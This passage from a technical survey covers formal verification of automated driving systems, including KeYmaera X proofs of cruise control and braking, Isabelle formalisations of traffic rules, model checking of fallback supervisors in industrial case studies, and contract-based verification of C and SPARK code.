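Finding the invariant is usually the hardest part. The older KeYmaera could already search for invariants, and language models have recently extended what can be automated. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, tried five hard problems that KeYmaera X could not solve automatically. In their system, GPT-5 proposes a proof script, KeYmaera X runs it, and the model summarizes what went wrong before trying again. This solved all five problems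 within a limit of eight runs and 24 dollars each. Without the summaries, it solved two. A human expert had needed three days for one of the problems, a cooling system for a nuclear plant.

None of the five problems concerned a car, though one involved a train with air brakes. A wrong suggestion from the language model wastes a run but cannot produce a false theorem, because KeYmaera X checks the proof.

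### Cruise control for any number of cars

The obstacle in the example stands still. In *Adaptive Cruise Control* (2011), Loos, Platzer and Nistor replaced it with a moving car and then extended the proof to a whole highway.

Their basic model has a leader and a follower. The leader can accelerate or brake as it likes within physical limits, with a hardest possible braking rate of *B*. The follower can count only on a weaker rate, *b*. It is free to accelerate if

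*x*<sub>f</sub> + *v*<sub>f</sub>²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*A*ε²/2 + ε*v*<sub>f</sub>) < *x*<sub>l</sub> + *v*<sub>l</sub>²/(2*B*)

where f marks the follower and l the leader. The left side is the follower's worst-case stopping point, as before. The right side is where the leader would stop if it braked as hard as it could. If both cars travel at 20 m/s and the leader can brake at 8 m/s², it stops within 25 metres. With the earlier numbers for the follower, the gap has to be just over 11 metres.

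In a queue of cars, each driver reacts a little after the one in front, and these delays could add up to a crash. Loos and colleagues gave every car an index and used an extension of dL that can express statements about all cars at once. They proved that each car stays safely behind every car ahead of it, not only the one directly in front.

When two cars move into the same lane at once, one just ahead of a third car and one just behind it, the third car can receive conflicting requests to slow down for one and speed up for the other. The model avoids this by letting a car enter a lane only if it is already at a safe distance from its new leader and its new follower. During the change, the car occupies both lanes. The final theorem is that if every car starts at a safe distance from the one ahead, no cars ever collide, for any number of cars and lanes.

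The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- Every car on the highway obeys the control rules.
- The lanes are straight, and nobody reverses.
- A new acceleration takes effect at once.
- Accurate information about the car ahead arrives within ε seconds.

Because of its assumption about other cars, the highway theorem describes fully automated traffic. The two-car theorem is more useful for a single ADS among human drivers, since its only assumption about the leader is that it obeys physical limits. However, the two-car theorem does not cover a human who cuts in too closely.

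Loos and colleagues built the proof in layers to reduce the effort. They proved the two-car model in KeYmaera, and the arguments about lanes and highways use that result without proving it again. An engineer who changes the cruise controller therefore has to redo only the two-car proof. An earlier method by Damm and colleagues required people to prove eighteen conditions by hand for two cars.

*Stop and Go Adaptive Cruise Control* gets from a general proof to a particular design in a different way, by starting with an abstract description of a class of safe controllers and showing that a more detailed design stays within that class. KeYmaera verifies the safety of the design together with the car's motion, and a Simulink version is used to test its performance.

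### An in-lane controller from Zenseact

*Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) applies the method at Zenseact, a Swedish company that develops driving software, to a feature that drives within one lane without supervision. A nominal controller, which can have any design, proposes an acceleration. A much simpler safety controller accepts the proposal or replaces it with full braking, so only the safety controller needs a detailed proof. A situation assessment component supplies a critical position that the car must not pass, such as a red light or the back of a queue.

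Their most basic model uses the same distance test and invariant as the braking example, but the critical position can change in every cycle as long as the car can still stop before it.

They then varied the design. One version allows a speed limit at the critical position instead of a full stop. Another is more permissive because it uses the acceleration the nominal controller actually requested rather than the highest possible acceleration, *A*. Simply replacing *A* with the requested value introduces an error that is easy to miss.

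Suppose the car is moving at 1 m/s, the obstacle is 10 centimetres away, and the controller runs once a second. The nominal controller requests gentle braking at 2 m/s². The car needs half a second and 25 centimetres to stop, so it will hit the obstacle. But the formula calculates a full second of motion, as if the car rolled back to its starting point after stopping, and so gives the required distance as only 8 centimetres. Selvaraj and colleagues corrected the test by treating a stop within the cycle as a separate case. They found the error because their model can end the motion at any moment. A model that checked only the end of each cycle would not have revealed it.

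Five theorems establish that five versions of the controller are safe, and a sixth compares three of those versions. It shows that the corrected permissive controller never needs a larger distance than the other two, for any permitted values of the constants. This matters commercially because passengers may reject a car that often brakes hard for no visible reason. The comparison involves only arithmetic, so its proof needed no invariant.

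The assumptions of the proof also became requirements for other teams. Selvaraj and colleagues started from a safety goal in the sense of ISO 26262, to avoid collisions with objects in front, and derived functional safety requirements from the model:

- The nominal controller must keep its requests within the stated limits.
- Situation assessment must report a critical position that leaves the car room to stop.
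- The vehicle control must carry out the chosen acceleration.

The model also assumes that the car never rolls backwards, so steep and slippery roads may have to be left out of the operational design domain (ODD). Part 6 of ISO 26262 gives little guidance on proofs about a car and its controller together, so a list of these assumptions may be as useful to an assessor as the theorem, because it shows which claims still need evidence.

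Situation assessment cannot always meet its requirement. If a child runs into the road 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, no critical position both protects the child and leaves room to stop, so the theorem does not apply. The requirement on vehicle control is idealised, because real brakes respond with delays and errors. Selvaraj and colleagues note that dL can describe these effects, but that suitable invariants then become harder to find. They found all their invariants by hand, and say that this and identifying the right assumptions were the main effort.

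### Variable brakes and a car behind

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) relaxes the assumption that the car brakes at one known rate. Its model, built for a shared highway problem from the ABZ 2025 conference, allows both the reaction time and the braking force to vary from moment to moment within bounds.

The safety test has to use the weakest guaranteed braking force, because a car that is braking hard now may not brake as hard in the next cycle. The test also has a separate case for a car that stops before the controller's next decision. The obvious formula for the Zenseact controller failed in that case.

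The proof also covers a car approaching from behind, where braking does not help and the fallback is to accelerate. Prebet and colleagues reused the braking argument by describing the scene from the viewpoint of an observer moving at the speed limit. To this observer, both cars travel backwards, and a car that accelerates to the limit comes to a stop. The theorem excludes collisions for a trip of any length. It applies only to two cars on a straight lane, and both must stay within the speed limit and start far enough apart for the fallback to work.

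### Steering

Steering is harder to verify than braking. A common description of a turning car, the kinematic bicycle model, contains sines, cosines and a tangent, which KeYmaera X handles poorly. Ishii avoided them in a proof about Autoware, an open-source ADS, by describing the scene from the car's own position. If the next waypoint on the planned path lies *x* metres ahead and *y* metres to the left, and the car drives along an arc of curvature *k*, then

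*x*′ = *v*(*ky* − 1) and *y*′ = −*vkx*

These equations contain only products and sums. Bohrer and colleagues developed the model for a ground robot, and Ishii adapted it to Autoware's steering and speed control.

Ishii proved that the waypoint always stays within a set tolerance of the arc that the car follows, and that the car has a suitable speed whenever it is close to the waypoint. A parked car could satisfy a safety theorem, so Ishii also proved that a moving car with the waypoint ahead can reach it. Once Ishii had split the safety proof into cases, an automatic tactic could show that the motion preserves most parts of the invariant, but the speed conditions needed further algebra by hand. To prove that the car can reach the waypoint, Ishii had to supply a quantity that keeps decreasing as the car approaches.

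The proof concerns a simplified model, so Ishii compared it with recorded simulator runs of the real software, Autoware. With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, Autoware satisfied the model's conditions and reached the waypoint in 84 per cent of the stretches in a simple simulator and 77 per cent in a more detailed one. In most of the remaining stretches, the software broke one of the theorem's conditions, so the theorem did not apply.

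Following a path closely prevents a collision only if the path is clear. Ishii reports that Mitsch and colleagues verified a variant of the same robot model for avoiding obstacles. For evasive manoeuvres, Loos and colleagues cite work by Althoff and colleagues on a wrong-way driver who threatens two automated cars on a three-lane road. Althoff's group used reachability analysis, which calculates every position that a car could reach, and verified manoeuvres at constant speed in that one situation. Emergency swerving remains a weak point for all such proofs because the bicycle model assumes that the tyres do not slip sideways, which is least accurate when a car turns sharply at speed.

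Methods from two 2026 papers could make more realistic models easier to handle. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* presents a program that turns the result of a reachability calculation into a dL proof. The program does not need to be trusted, because KeYmaera X checks the proof. The benchmarks include oscillators but no cars, and the results hold only for a limited time, which could be enough for a manoeuvre that lasts a few seconds. *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* adds proof rules for control barrier functions, which control engineers already use to keep a system away from a dangerous boundary. KeYmaera X did not yet include these rules when the paper appeared in August.

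### Traffic rules in Isabelle

KeYmaera X is specialised for hybrid programs. Isabelle/HOL is a general theorem prover in which users can define almost any mathematical object, including a traffic law, a road map or a list of recorded positions. Rocq, formerly called Coq, is similarly general but has a different logic, and was used to verify the CompCert compiler. In both general provers, however, users have to build or import the theory of motion that is built into KeYmaera X. Kabra and colleagues mention IsaVODEs, an Isabelle extension that supports hybrid systems.

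The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep enough distance to avoid a collision if the car ahead brakes suddenly, but does not specify the distance. In *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (2016), Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff used the theorem prover Isabelle to make this rule precise. They chose Isabelle for its library of real analysis, its ability to generate executable code and its checking of every proof step.

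The analysis compares where the two cars would stop. There is no collision if the follower would stop before the leader's present position, and there must be one if it would stop at or beyond the leader's final position. Between these extremes, the order in which the cars come to rest is not always enough to determine whether they collide.

For example, suppose a car at 30 m/s follows a lorry at 20 m/s. The car can brake at 8 m/s² and the lorry at 4 m/s². The car needs 56.25 metres to stop and the lorry 50, so a gap of 10 metres seems sufficient. But the car is initially 10 m/s faster, and it closes 12.5 metres before the two speeds match. It hits the lorry while both are still moving. For such cases, Rizaldi and colleagues proved that the gap must exceed

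(*v*<sub>l</sub> − *v*<sub>f</sub>)²/(2(*b*<sub>f</sub> − *b*<sub>l</sub>))

where *b*<sub>f</sub> and *b*<sub>l</sub> are the braking rates of the follower and the leader.

The cruise control proof by Loos and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that the leader's hardest braking is at least as strong as the braking the follower can count on. The two vehicles then cannot collide while braking if the follower's stopping point is behind the leader's. Selvaraj and colleagues suggest, as one option, placing the critical position at the point where the leader would stop. However, a car following a lorry with weak brakes could stay behind that position and still hit the lorry before the lorry reaches it. *SanDRA* (2025), which checks driving decisions proposed by a language model, also uses a safe distance based on stopping distances, plus the distance travelled during the reaction time.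 Such a formula is reliable only if the car ahead is assumed to brake at least as hard as the car behind.

The Isabelle proof took moderate effort, with about 80 lines to show that any collision in the intermediate case happens while both cars are moving, and about 130 to prove the exact conditions for it. Rizaldi and colleagues had to work out the distance by hand, because the full formula has seven variables and appeared too complex for an automatic procedure in a related prover. The resulting checker is sound and complete, meaning that it accepts a distance exactly when the model contains no collision. They ran it on recorded traffic from US Highway 101. The model initially assumed that an automated car reacts instantly, but they later dropped this assumption.

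That later work, by Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017), covers the German rules on overtaking. Lawyers and computer scientists together translated the text into temporal logic, which describes how facts change over time. For example, the law forbids a driver who moves into the left lane to endanger anyone following there. The formal version is

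G (*begin-overtaking* → *sd-rear*)

where G means "at all times" and *sd-rear* means that the car keeps a safe distance from the vehicles behind it.

Each term then needed a numerical definition. To decide when a car is overtaking, the program has to detect when the car touches the lane marking, fully enters the next lane, and returns. Rizaldi and colleagues defined lanes as areas between two chains of line segments and proved that their function detects these moments correctly. Isabelle then generated code that can check a car's recorded data after an accident. The definition of a lane excludes right-angled turns, which is acceptable on a highway but not in a city.

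Isabelle guarantees that the code follows the definitions, but whether those definitions express the law is a legal judgement. The German rule allows a car to make the driver behind slow down, as long as that driver can do so without danger. Rizaldi and colleagues therefore read "endangered" as a failure to keep a safe distance, but a court could read it differently. Because the definition is explicit, lawyers can at least dispute it without studying the code.

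Proofs also need maintenance when the prover changes. Ishii had to redo the ground robot proofs from scratch because recent versions of KeYmaera X lacked several tactics that the originals used. Rizaldi and Immler placed their safe-distance proof in the Archive of Formal Proofs in 2020. The archive's maintainers update its contents for new releases of Isabelle, and a version of this proof from February 2026 is available there. Cars stay on the road for many years, so a manufacturer that relies on a proof has to budget for keeping it checkable.

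## How are a vehicle's discrete decisions checked exhaustively?

Proofs about braking distances treat the car's motion as continuous. An automated driving system (ADS) also makes decisions that have only a few possible outcomes, such as whether to start a lane change, which of two computers should control the brakes, or when to abandon the trip and stop. Engineers can model these decisions as a finite state machine, which has a fixed set of modes and rules for moving between them. A model checker can then search every sequence of decisions that the rules allow.

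### A supervisor with three modes

Suppose a car relies on one forward sensor. Its supervisor can choose normal driving, degraded driving at low speed while the sensor restarts, or a safe stop at the roadside, which lasts until a mechanic resets the system. In every cycle, the supervisor checks the sensor and selects the mode for the next cycle:

| Current mode | Next mode if the sensor works | Next mode if the sensor has failed |
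|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Degraded 1 |
| Degraded 1 | Normal | Degraded 2 |
| Degraded 2 | Normal | Degraded 3 |
| Degraded 3 | Normal | Safe stop |
| Safe stop | Safe stop | Safe stop |

The number counts the cycles spent in degraded mode. Each state of the model combines one of the five rows with the condition of the sensor, working or failed, so there are ten states. The model also has to describe the surroundings, and here the sensor may fail or recover in any cycle, so every state has two possible successors.

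The requirement is that after a sensor failure the car always reaches a safe stop. Engineers often write such requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL). As in the formal overtaking rule, G means "at all times", while F *p* means that *p* holds now or in some later cycle. The requirement becomes

G (*failed* → F *stop*)

Lane changes can be treated in the same way. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) includes the rule that a car moves to the right only if it believes this is safe:

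G (*change-right* → *believes-safe-right*)

A proof of this rule shows that the software never changes lanes against its own information, but that information may be wrong. The check also confirmed that the decision software obeys the constraints that Loos and colleagues assumed in their proof about moving cars.

A single forbidden lane change disproves the second formula, which makes it a safety property, meaning that a finite run is enough to violate it. F *stop* is a liveness property. No finite run can disprove it, since the car might still stop later, so its counterexample is a loop that the system can repeat forever. F *stop* is also a weak requirement, because a car that drives on for an hour before stopping satisfies it. ISO 26262 sets a fault tolerant time interval, so the final requirement needs a deadline in cycles.

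### How the search exposes a design error

The checker starts from normal driving with a working sensor, adds the two successors of that state, then their successors, and continues until it finds no new states. To check a safety property, it only has to look for a forbidden state among those it reaches.

Liveness takes more work. Krook (2019), in *Correct-by-Construction Tactical Planners for Automated Cars*, describes the usual method. The tool builds a second state machine that accepts exactly the runs that violate the requirement, combines it with the model, and searches for a loop that both allow. In this example, the second machine amounts to a flag that goes up when the sensor fails and down when the car is in safe stop. A loop in which the flag stays up is a violation, and the design contains one:

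| Cycle | Sensor | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works | Normal |
| 2 | Failed | Normal |
| 3 | Works | Degraded 1 |
| 4 | Failed | Normal |

The state in cycle 4 is the same as in cycle 2, so the car can alternate between the two modes for the rest of the trip. A loose connector could cause this. A tester who unplugs the sensor and leaves it unplugged will see the car enter safe stop four cycles later, as intended, and miss the error.

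One repair is to keep counting in degraded mode even if the sensor recovers. The car then always stops within four cycles of a failure, but a single brief dropout ends the trip. If that is too strict, the engineers can let the car resume normal driving after the first two dropouts and stop at the third. This design violates the original formula, so they also have to weaken the requirement, for example to

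G F *failed* → F *stop*

which means that a sensor that keeps failing eventually leads to a stop. The checker can analyse either version, but people have to decide which one is acceptable.

### Switching to a backup at BMW

*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System*, by Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, applies the method to a BMW system in road testing. Nobody supervises the car, so it has to keep driving for a while after a failure. The system has two channels, each with its own brakes and steering, and can run in one normal mode and three fallback modes. Seven state machines on separate computers together select the mode. They have thirty states in total and more than six thousand possible combinations of states.

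One of the safety goals rated ASIL D, the strictest level, requires the logic to activate a working fallback within 200 milliseconds of a failure. Schmid and colleagues translated the safety goals into LTL and checked them with NuSMV, an open-source model checker. Some formulas specify which mode must follow a particular failure. Others forbid two modes from being active at once, or forbid any return from a fallback to normal driving. Forbidding that return would rule out the loop in the sensor example.

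They organised the work around the demands of ISO 26262:

| Demand of the standard | What the BMW team did |
|---|---|
| Trace requirements to safety goals | Derived the formulas from six safety goals |
| Consider the relevant faults | Checked 48 single failures and 2,256 ordered pairs |
| Validate the specification | Altered formulas on purpose to see whether the result changed, and had experts review them |
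| Justify reliance on the tool | Planted errors in the model to confirm that NuSMV reported them |
| Confirm the work independently | Obtained an outside review |

The analysis is limited to pairs of faults because ISO 26262 treats combinations of three or more as safe unless the safety concept specifies otherwise. The order within a pair matters because the first failure can change how the system should react to the second.

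A formula "if A, then B" is true whenever A never happens, so a mistake in A can make a worthless requirement pass. To catch this common problem, the team replaced B with its opposite and expected a violation. If the altered formula had also passed, the original was not testing anything.

A typical single failure took about four minutes to check on an ordinary four-core computer, and all pairs of failures together took seven days. The search found one error, in which the recovery of a communication bus could activate two operating modes at once if the timing was right. Schmid and colleagues call this failure theoretical, but a manual failure analysis easily misses such events because it considers the final effect of each failure and cannot follow billions of possible sequences.

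### A supervisor for safe stops

*Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor* (Krook, Svensson and colleagues, 2019) deals with a driverless car that travels from one car park to another. One planner handles the car parks and another handles the road between them. A third brings the car to a safe place, such as the hard shoulder, if the satellite positioning fails or a planner cannot produce a path. The supervisor switches between the three planners. An automatic emergency brake is the last resort.

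They used the model checker SPIN to prove seven properties, including these:

- The car is always stationary at some future time.
- A safe stop happens only if a failure has occurred.
- If a failure occurs, the third planner stops the car. If that planner fails too, the emergency brake does.

The second property matters because a supervisor that stopped the car at random would satisfy the other two. Krook and colleagues also used SPIN to try to prove that the car can never reach its destination. SPIN returned a counterexample, which was a complete, successful trip. This check takes little effort and rules out a model that is safe only because the car can never finish a trip.

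The model includes the car's motion along paths of up to 1,500 small steps, and Krook reports that SPIN could not handle much more. The team ran the checker repeatedly while designing the supervisor, which exposed bad requirements and solutions early. Simulations and drives in a research vehicle, including one with an injected positioning failure, revealed no further errors. These trials show that the verified software worked with the rest of the car, though they were not exhaustive.

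### Lane changes at Zenuity

Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2019), in *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle*, checked the code of an existing module at Zenuity, the predecessor of Zenseact. The module receives requests such as "change left" from a high-level planner, keeps track of the manoeuvre, and instructs the path planner. The requirement was that the car always moves to the side it has indicated.

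It did not. Earlier work at the company had shown that the car could indicate right, check the right lane for traffic, and then move left once the right lane was clear. Selvaraj and colleagues used this known error to compare three tools:

| Tool | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supremica | 20 variables and 1,522,117 reachable states | Violation in under a second, with a trace of 43 events |
| TLC, the checker for the language TLA<sup>+</sup> | 250 lines and 20 variables | Violation, with a trace of 5 steps |
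| SPARK | The module rewritten in a subset of the language Ada, with contracts | Some contracts unproved, cause unclear |

The traces from Supremica and TLC show the same fault. Supremica's trace is longer because its model splits one call of the module into several events. Selvaraj and colleagues consider such traces the main benefit of the effort for a company. SPARK, a deductive verifier, did not produce a counterexample clear enough to establish why its proofs had failed.

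They conclude that Supremica and TLA<sup>+</sup> suit the system, architecture and design levels of ISO 26262, while SPARK suits verifying software units. The comparison is not entirely fair to SPARK, because the team wrote the code first and added the contracts later, an approach they found inefficient.

### When there are too many states

Every component multiplies the number of states, which computer scientists call state explosion. The effect is easy to see in a study from Bosch and Volkswagen's software company Cariad. König, Heinzemann and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, checked the part of a highway planner that decides on lane changes. Their model surrounds the car with other vehicles that accelerate, brake and change lanes almost as they please, provided that the car could still avoid a crash by reacting at once. The running times depend heavily on the number of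 these vehicles:

| Other vehicles | Bounded search | Full search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 minute | 30 seconds |
| 2 | About 1 minute | 1 to 7 hours |
| 3 | About 2 minutes | 16.6 hours |
| 4 | About 2 minutes | 5.7 days |
| 10 | About 20 minutes | – |

These averages cover only the runs that finished. Some full searches with three or four vehicles ran for weeks without a result.

Two other vehicles were enough to reveal both serious errors. In the first, the planner tracked only the nearest vehicle ahead. When that vehicle pulled out of the lane and accelerated, the car accelerated too and hit a second vehicle braking hard in front. In the second, the car and a vehicle two lanes away moved into the free lane between them at the same time.

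A bounded search looks for violations only within a fixed number of steps. The tool encodes all runs of that length as one formula, and a solver checks whether any of them breaks the requirement. This finds errors quickly, but it doesn't rule out violations in longer runs unless someone can show that any violation would already appear within the fixed number of steps.

*Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner, 2020) describes a version of the BMW model with about 1,500 lines, 69 variables and 38 LTL formulas. Full searches ran out of memory or ran for hours before the team stopped them. With the search limited to 70 steps, checking all 1,806 failure cases took about 30 hours on 40 processor cores. Each step represents 10 milliseconds, so the search covers only the first 0.7 seconds of operation. The team reasoned that this was enough because the system starts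 up within 15 steps and settles again soon after each failure.

This is plausible for switching logic, but a system can appear settled and still change later. The faulty brake monitor appears settled after three missing messages, but its count wraps round at the 256th, so a search of 70 steps would miss the fault. Fritzsch and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may make their results unsound and suggest raising it.

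Compositional checking simplifies each component before combining it with the others. Supremica can do this while preserving every conflict that might leave the system stuck, so it never has to build the full set of combined states.

Abstraction removes detail from the model itself. In a later model of the safe-stop problem, Krook replaced all positions along a path with a single state and the speed with "driving" or "stopped". The resulting model is much smaller and applies to paths of any length, but it can no longer express requirements such as "do not pass the end of the path". Krook considers this conflict between detailed requirements and general planners a central obstacle. Because of it, verifying lane changes and merging probably requires combining discrete checks with proofs about distances.

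### Constructing a supervisor instead of checking one

A counterexample shows that a design is wrong but not how to fix it. With supervisory control theory, engineers can compute a correct supervisor directly. They describe everything the system could do, called the plant, and specify the behaviour they want. They also divide events into controllable ones, which the supervisor can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, which it cannot.

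Suppose a route leads through a tunnel with nowhere to stop, and the specification forbids a sensor failure inside it. Synthesis proceeds by elimination:

1. Remove the forbidden state, "in the tunnel with a failed sensor".
2. Remove "in the tunnel with a working sensor" as well, because the supervisor cannot prevent the sensor from failing there.
3. Disable the controllable event "enter the tunnel", which leads to a removed state.
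4. Remove any state from which the car can no longer reach a desired state, such as its destination.
5. Repeat until nothing changes.

If there is another road, the supervisor keeps the car on it. If there is none, the tool removes every state and reports that no supervisor exists. The supervisor is as permissive as possible, disabling an event only when necessary, so another program must choose among the events that remain.

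Reactive synthesis, a related method, treats the problem as a game between the car and its surroundings and produces one response to each input. It can guarantee that the car reaches a goal, whereas the earlier method's supervisor only guarantees that the goal stays reachable. However, adding an unrelated requirement and rerunning the tool can remove a useful behaviour that nobody specified.

Krook tried to use synthesis to repair Zenuity's lane-change module. The computed supervisor satisfied the specification by restricting which requests the module could receive, which left the faulty code unchanged. The model was made for verification and did not separate the module from its surroundings, so the tool treated incoming requests as controllable. One form of the supervisor had 700 states, too many to inspect. Krook understood the problem only because Supremica could also express the supervisor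 as short conditions attached to the original model.

Krook, Kianfar and Fabian (2020) computed the safe-stop planner with both methods in *Formal Synthesis of Safe Stop Tactical Planners for an Automated Vehicle*. The requirements from the earlier verification were a helpful start but incomplete, since they covered only the properties that had seemed worth checking. Inspecting the computed planners also revealed errors in the requirements and in the model of the surroundings.

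These experiences suggest that verification is the better choice when code already exists or when only a few properties matter. Synthesis suits a small new component whose requirements the team can state in full, and it forces engineers to write down their assumptions about the surroundings. Krook found that results became very hard to understand beyond about 20 closely connected states. Synthesis loses much of its advantage if engineers then have to review and simulate the computed planner to find out what it does.

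### Getting a faithful model

In both the safe-stop and Zenuity studies, people translated the software by hand into a model in the checker's language. Manual translation can introduce mistakes, and Krook and colleagues point out that a proof becomes invalid if the code changes but the model isn't updated.

The BMW model simplifies the real system by updating all seven computers at the same instant. The real computers run at their own pace and exchange messages in varying order. Fritzsch and colleagues tried an older NuSMV feature for independent timing, but it allowed a computer to stay idle indefinitely and produced many false alarms. They returned to the synchronous model, which can miss errors caused by the order of execution.

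König and colleagues' tool automatically generates the model from the planner's C++ code. Developers only add comments that link variables to quantities such as the car's speed. Coworkers without model-checking experience could maintain these comments for everyday changes. The excerpt they checked has over 1,000 lines but no loops or recursion, which would be harder to handle.

König and colleagues also replayed each counterexample in a simulator with the complete driving software, which confirmed both errors. Replaying can expose a false alarm but not an error the checker missed, because a missed error produces no counterexample. The model assumes perfect sensors and advances in one-second steps, and the researchers leave open what a proof of correctness in such a model implies for a real car.

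A model can also be learned from the software's behaviour. *Model Learning* (Ali, Sun and Zhao, 2019) surveys methods that build models of black-box systems automatically. In active learning, a program feeds sequences of inputs to the software, records the outputs, and builds a state machine that reproduces them. It then searches for input sequences for which the state machine's outputs differ from the software's, and uses any it finds to refine the state machine. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) combines such learning with statistical methods and includes an autopilot among its case studies.

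The weakness of this method is that the learner may stop too early. For the faulty brake monitor, it would soon propose a machine with four states, for zero, one, two, and three or more missing messages in a row. This machine agrees with the code on every sequence with fewer than 256 consecutive missing messages. Unless the learner tests an outage of at least 256 messages, it will accept the machine, and a model checker will then verify the machine and miss the fault in the code.

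## How is program code proved to meet its requirements?

A proof about a model can miss a fault in the program, whether a person wrote the model or a tool learned it. Code verifiers, such as deductive verifiers, abstract interpreters and bounded model checkers, avoid this problem by analysing the source code itself. They differ in how much human help they need and which kinds of error they rule out.

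### A contract for a brake limiter

Suppose a brake controller receives a requested deceleration and adds a correction for the slope of the road, because a car going downhill has to brake harder to slow down at the same rate. The controller then limits the sum to what the brakes can deliver. In C, with all values in millimetres per second squared, the function might be:

```c
int limit(int request, int slope, int max)
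{
    int total = request + slope;
    if (total < 0)   return 0;
    if (total > max) return max;
    return total;
}
```

Engineers can write its contract in ACSL, a specification language for C, as a special comment above the function:

```c
/*@ requires 0 <= request <= 10000;
    requires -2000 <= slope <= 2000;
    requires 0 <= max <= 10000;
    assigns  \nothing;
    ensures  request + slope < 0 ==> \result == 0;
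    ensures  0 <= request + slope <= max
               ==> \result == request + slope;
    ensures  request + slope > max ==> \result == max;
*/
```

The `requires` lines are the precondition, which the caller must satisfy. The `ensures` lines are the postcondition, which the function guarantees in return. The symbol `==>` means "implies". The `assigns` line lists the memory outside the function that it may change, and here there is none. SPARK contracts have the same three parts, and SPARK programmers can also build limits such as 0 to 10,000 into variable types.

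Small functions like this are common in vehicle software. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar function as an example. It counts a timer up or down and keeps it between two limits.

### From code to formulas

Frama-C is an open-source platform for analysing C programs, and its WP plug-in is a deductive verifier. WP stands for "weakest precondition", the least that must be true before code runs to ensure that a given condition is true afterwards. In an example from *WP Plug-in Manual* (Baudin, Bobot and colleagues, 2026), *x* > 0 must hold after the statement `x = x + 1`, so *x* + 1 > 0 must hold before it. The tool finds this precondition by replacing *x* with *x* + 1 in the original condition.

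WP starts from a postcondition and works backwards in this way to the start of the function, following both branches of every `if`, to produce a formula *W*. If the precondition *P* implies *W*, the function satisfies the postcondition. The formula *P* → *W* is called a verification condition.

For the last `ensures` line of the limiter, the verification condition has one part for each path through the code. Let *s* be the sum of request and slope:

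| Path | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Returns 0 | If *s* < 0 and *s* > *max*, then 0 = *max* |
| Returns *max* | If *s* ≥ 0 and *s* > *max*, then *max* = *max* |
| Returns *total* | If 0 ≤ *s* ≤ *max* and *s* > *max*, then *s* = *max* |

The middle row is trivially true. The bottom row is true because *s* cannot be both at most *max* and greater than *max*. The top row is true only because the precondition requires *max* to be at least zero, so no number can be both negative and greater than *max*. Without that requirement, *s* = −1 and *max* = −5 would make the formula false.

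An automatic solver proves such a formula by looking for values that make it false. If the solver shows that none exist, the formula holds for every permitted input, about 400 billion in the limiter's case. WP first simplifies the formulas with its own engine, which settles the easy ones, and passes the rest to solvers such as Alt-Ergo and Z3. If these fail, a person can attempt the proof in an interactive prover.

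Replacing a variable with an expression works only if no other name refers to the same memory. If a pointer *p* refers to *x*, then `x = x + 1` also changes the value read through *p*. WP therefore needs a mathematical model of memory, and a more detailed model makes the formulas harder to prove. SPARK avoids much of this difficulty by restricting pointers so that two names cannot give access to the same changeable data.

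### What a failed proof looks like

If the programmer forgets the test for a negative sum, the function returns −1 on an uphill road with a request of 0 and a slope correction of −1, and the tool reports that it could not prove the first `ensures` line. AdaCore, which develops SPARK's verifier GNATprove, shows a similar mistake in a function that caps a value, where the programmer had written "maximum" instead of "minimum". GNATprove failed to prove the contract and gave a counterexample in which the function returned 65,535 for a value of 32,767 and an upper bound of 65,535.

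Overflow is easier to miss. Suppose the contract sets no upper limits on the request and the slope correction. A typical 32-bit C integer holds at most 2,147,483,647. If the planner uses this number to mean "brake as hard as possible" and the car is going downhill, adding the slope correction gives a sum that doesn't fit. The C standard leaves the result undefined, but on a typical processor the sum wraps round to a large negative number. The limiter then returns 0, so the car does not brake.

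With its default settings, WP would still prove all three `ensures` lines of this version. Baudin and colleagues explain that WP assumes that the program never causes a run-time error, and that by default it treats the addition of signed integers as if they had unlimited size. It prints only the warning "Missing RTE guards", where RTE stands for run-time error. The engineer has to switch on an option that adds a formula for each possible error, in this case

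−2,147,483,648 ≤ *request* + *slope* ≤ 2,147,483,647

which the solver cannot prove without limits on the inputs. An assessor who receives a WP report therefore needs to know which options the team used.

GNATprove checks for overflow automatically. In AdaCore's *Basic Examples*, it reports that adding 1 to *X* might overflow, gives the largest integer as an example value, and suggests a precondition on *X*. Once the engineer adds such preconditions to the limiter's contract, GNATprove can prove the limiter but not the planner's call to it. The failed proof is useful because it points to the planner, whose convention caused the problem.

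A failed proof does not always mean a bug. AdaCore's *How to Investigate Unproved Checks* lists six possible reasons:

- The code is wrong.
- The assertion is wrong.
- The program lacks an assertion that the proof needs.
- GNATprove's model of the program is too limited.
- The solver ran out of time.
- The solver is not capable of the proof.

Counterexamples help tell these apart, but they are not fully reliable. As *Counterexamples from Proof Failures in SPARK* explains, the tool builds them from candidate values that the solver returns when it finds no proof, and must translate these back into values of the program's variables. This helps explain why Selvaraj and colleagues could not determine the cause of SPARK's failure on Zenuity's lane-change module.

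### Loops

The backward calculation needs extra help with a loop, because the tool may not know how often the loop will run. Suppose the planner sends *n* decelerations for the next few seconds and the software limits each one:

```c
/*@ loop invariant 0 <= i <= n;
    loop invariant \forall integer k;
               0 <= k < i ==> 0 <= out[k] <= max;
    loop assigns i, out[0 .. n-1];
    loop variant n - i;
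*/
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
    out[i] = limit(in[i], slope, max);
```

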